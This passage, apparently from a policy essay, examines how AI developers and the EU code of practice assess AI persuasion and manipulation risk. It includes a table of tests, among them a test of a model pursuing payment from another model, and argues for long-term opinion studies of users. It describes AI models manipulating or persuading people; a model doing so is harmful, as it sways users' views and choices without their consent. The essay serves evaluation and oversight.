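The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, is voluntary and goes into more detail. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. Signatories must evaluate those models and monitor them after release, but they can choose among methods such as human studies and simulations. The code doesn't limit how much a model may change people's opinions or require follow-up surveys of users. This freedom helps explain how Google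 can address the same risk with nine experiments and OpenAI mainly with monitoring.

### Matching the test to the claim

The main tests differ in what they measure and when.

| Test | Outcome | When measured | Who is persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Agreement from 1 to 7 | Right after one written argument | People |
| OpenAI, ChangeMyView | How persuasive a reply seems | Right after reading it | Nobody; people act as judges |
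| OpenAI, MakeMePay | Payment | During one conversation | A language model |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Switched or strengthened views, small commitments | Right after one session | People |
| Kowal and colleagues | Whether the model tries to persuade | During the exchange | Nobody; the model's attempt is what counts |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 and 2026 | Policy attitudes, donations | Right after one conversation, with some later surveys | People |

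A single conversation is a sensible way to test for misuse. To test whether a fraudster could use a model to push risky investments, researchers should give the model that goal, make sure people listen to it, and compare its influence with that of the sales material fraudsters already have. DeepMind's investment study does roughly this.

To support a claim that its assistant doesn't sway users' politics, a company needs to test the model giving its ordinary answers, with no instruction to persuade. It also needs to know how often users ask about politics and what they read in reply, and to measure their opinions weeks or months later against those of a comparison group. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's framework requires this evidence, nor does the EU code.

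Both companies direct their monitoring after release at misuse and incidents, so it doesn't fill the gap. Investigators can find a network of accounts that uses a model to write propaganda, but a slightly one-sided answer about the minimum wage breaks no rule and prompts no incident report, even if a million people read it. OpenAI commits to updating its risk report if the way people use a model materially increases the risk, but it would have trouble noticing an increase in the risk of political influence without measuring people's opinions.

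In 2025, OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab to study how ChatGPT use relates to loneliness and emotional dependence. They followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks, and OpenAI also analysed real ChatGPT conversations. Researchers could use a similar study to ask people about their views on policies and which issues matter most to them.

A developer could recruit a large enough sample more easily than a university could, because the tens of thousands of people needed to detect a very small effect are a tiny fraction of a popular assistant's users. Some participants would need to use another source, such as an ordinary search engine, so that researchers could identify the assistant's own slant by comparison. European law treats political opinions as sensitive data, so the company would need explicit consent, and people who agree may differ from those who refuse. The company would also have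 an interest in finding no effect, so there is good reason for outside researchers to fix the analysis in advance and publish the result whatever it is.
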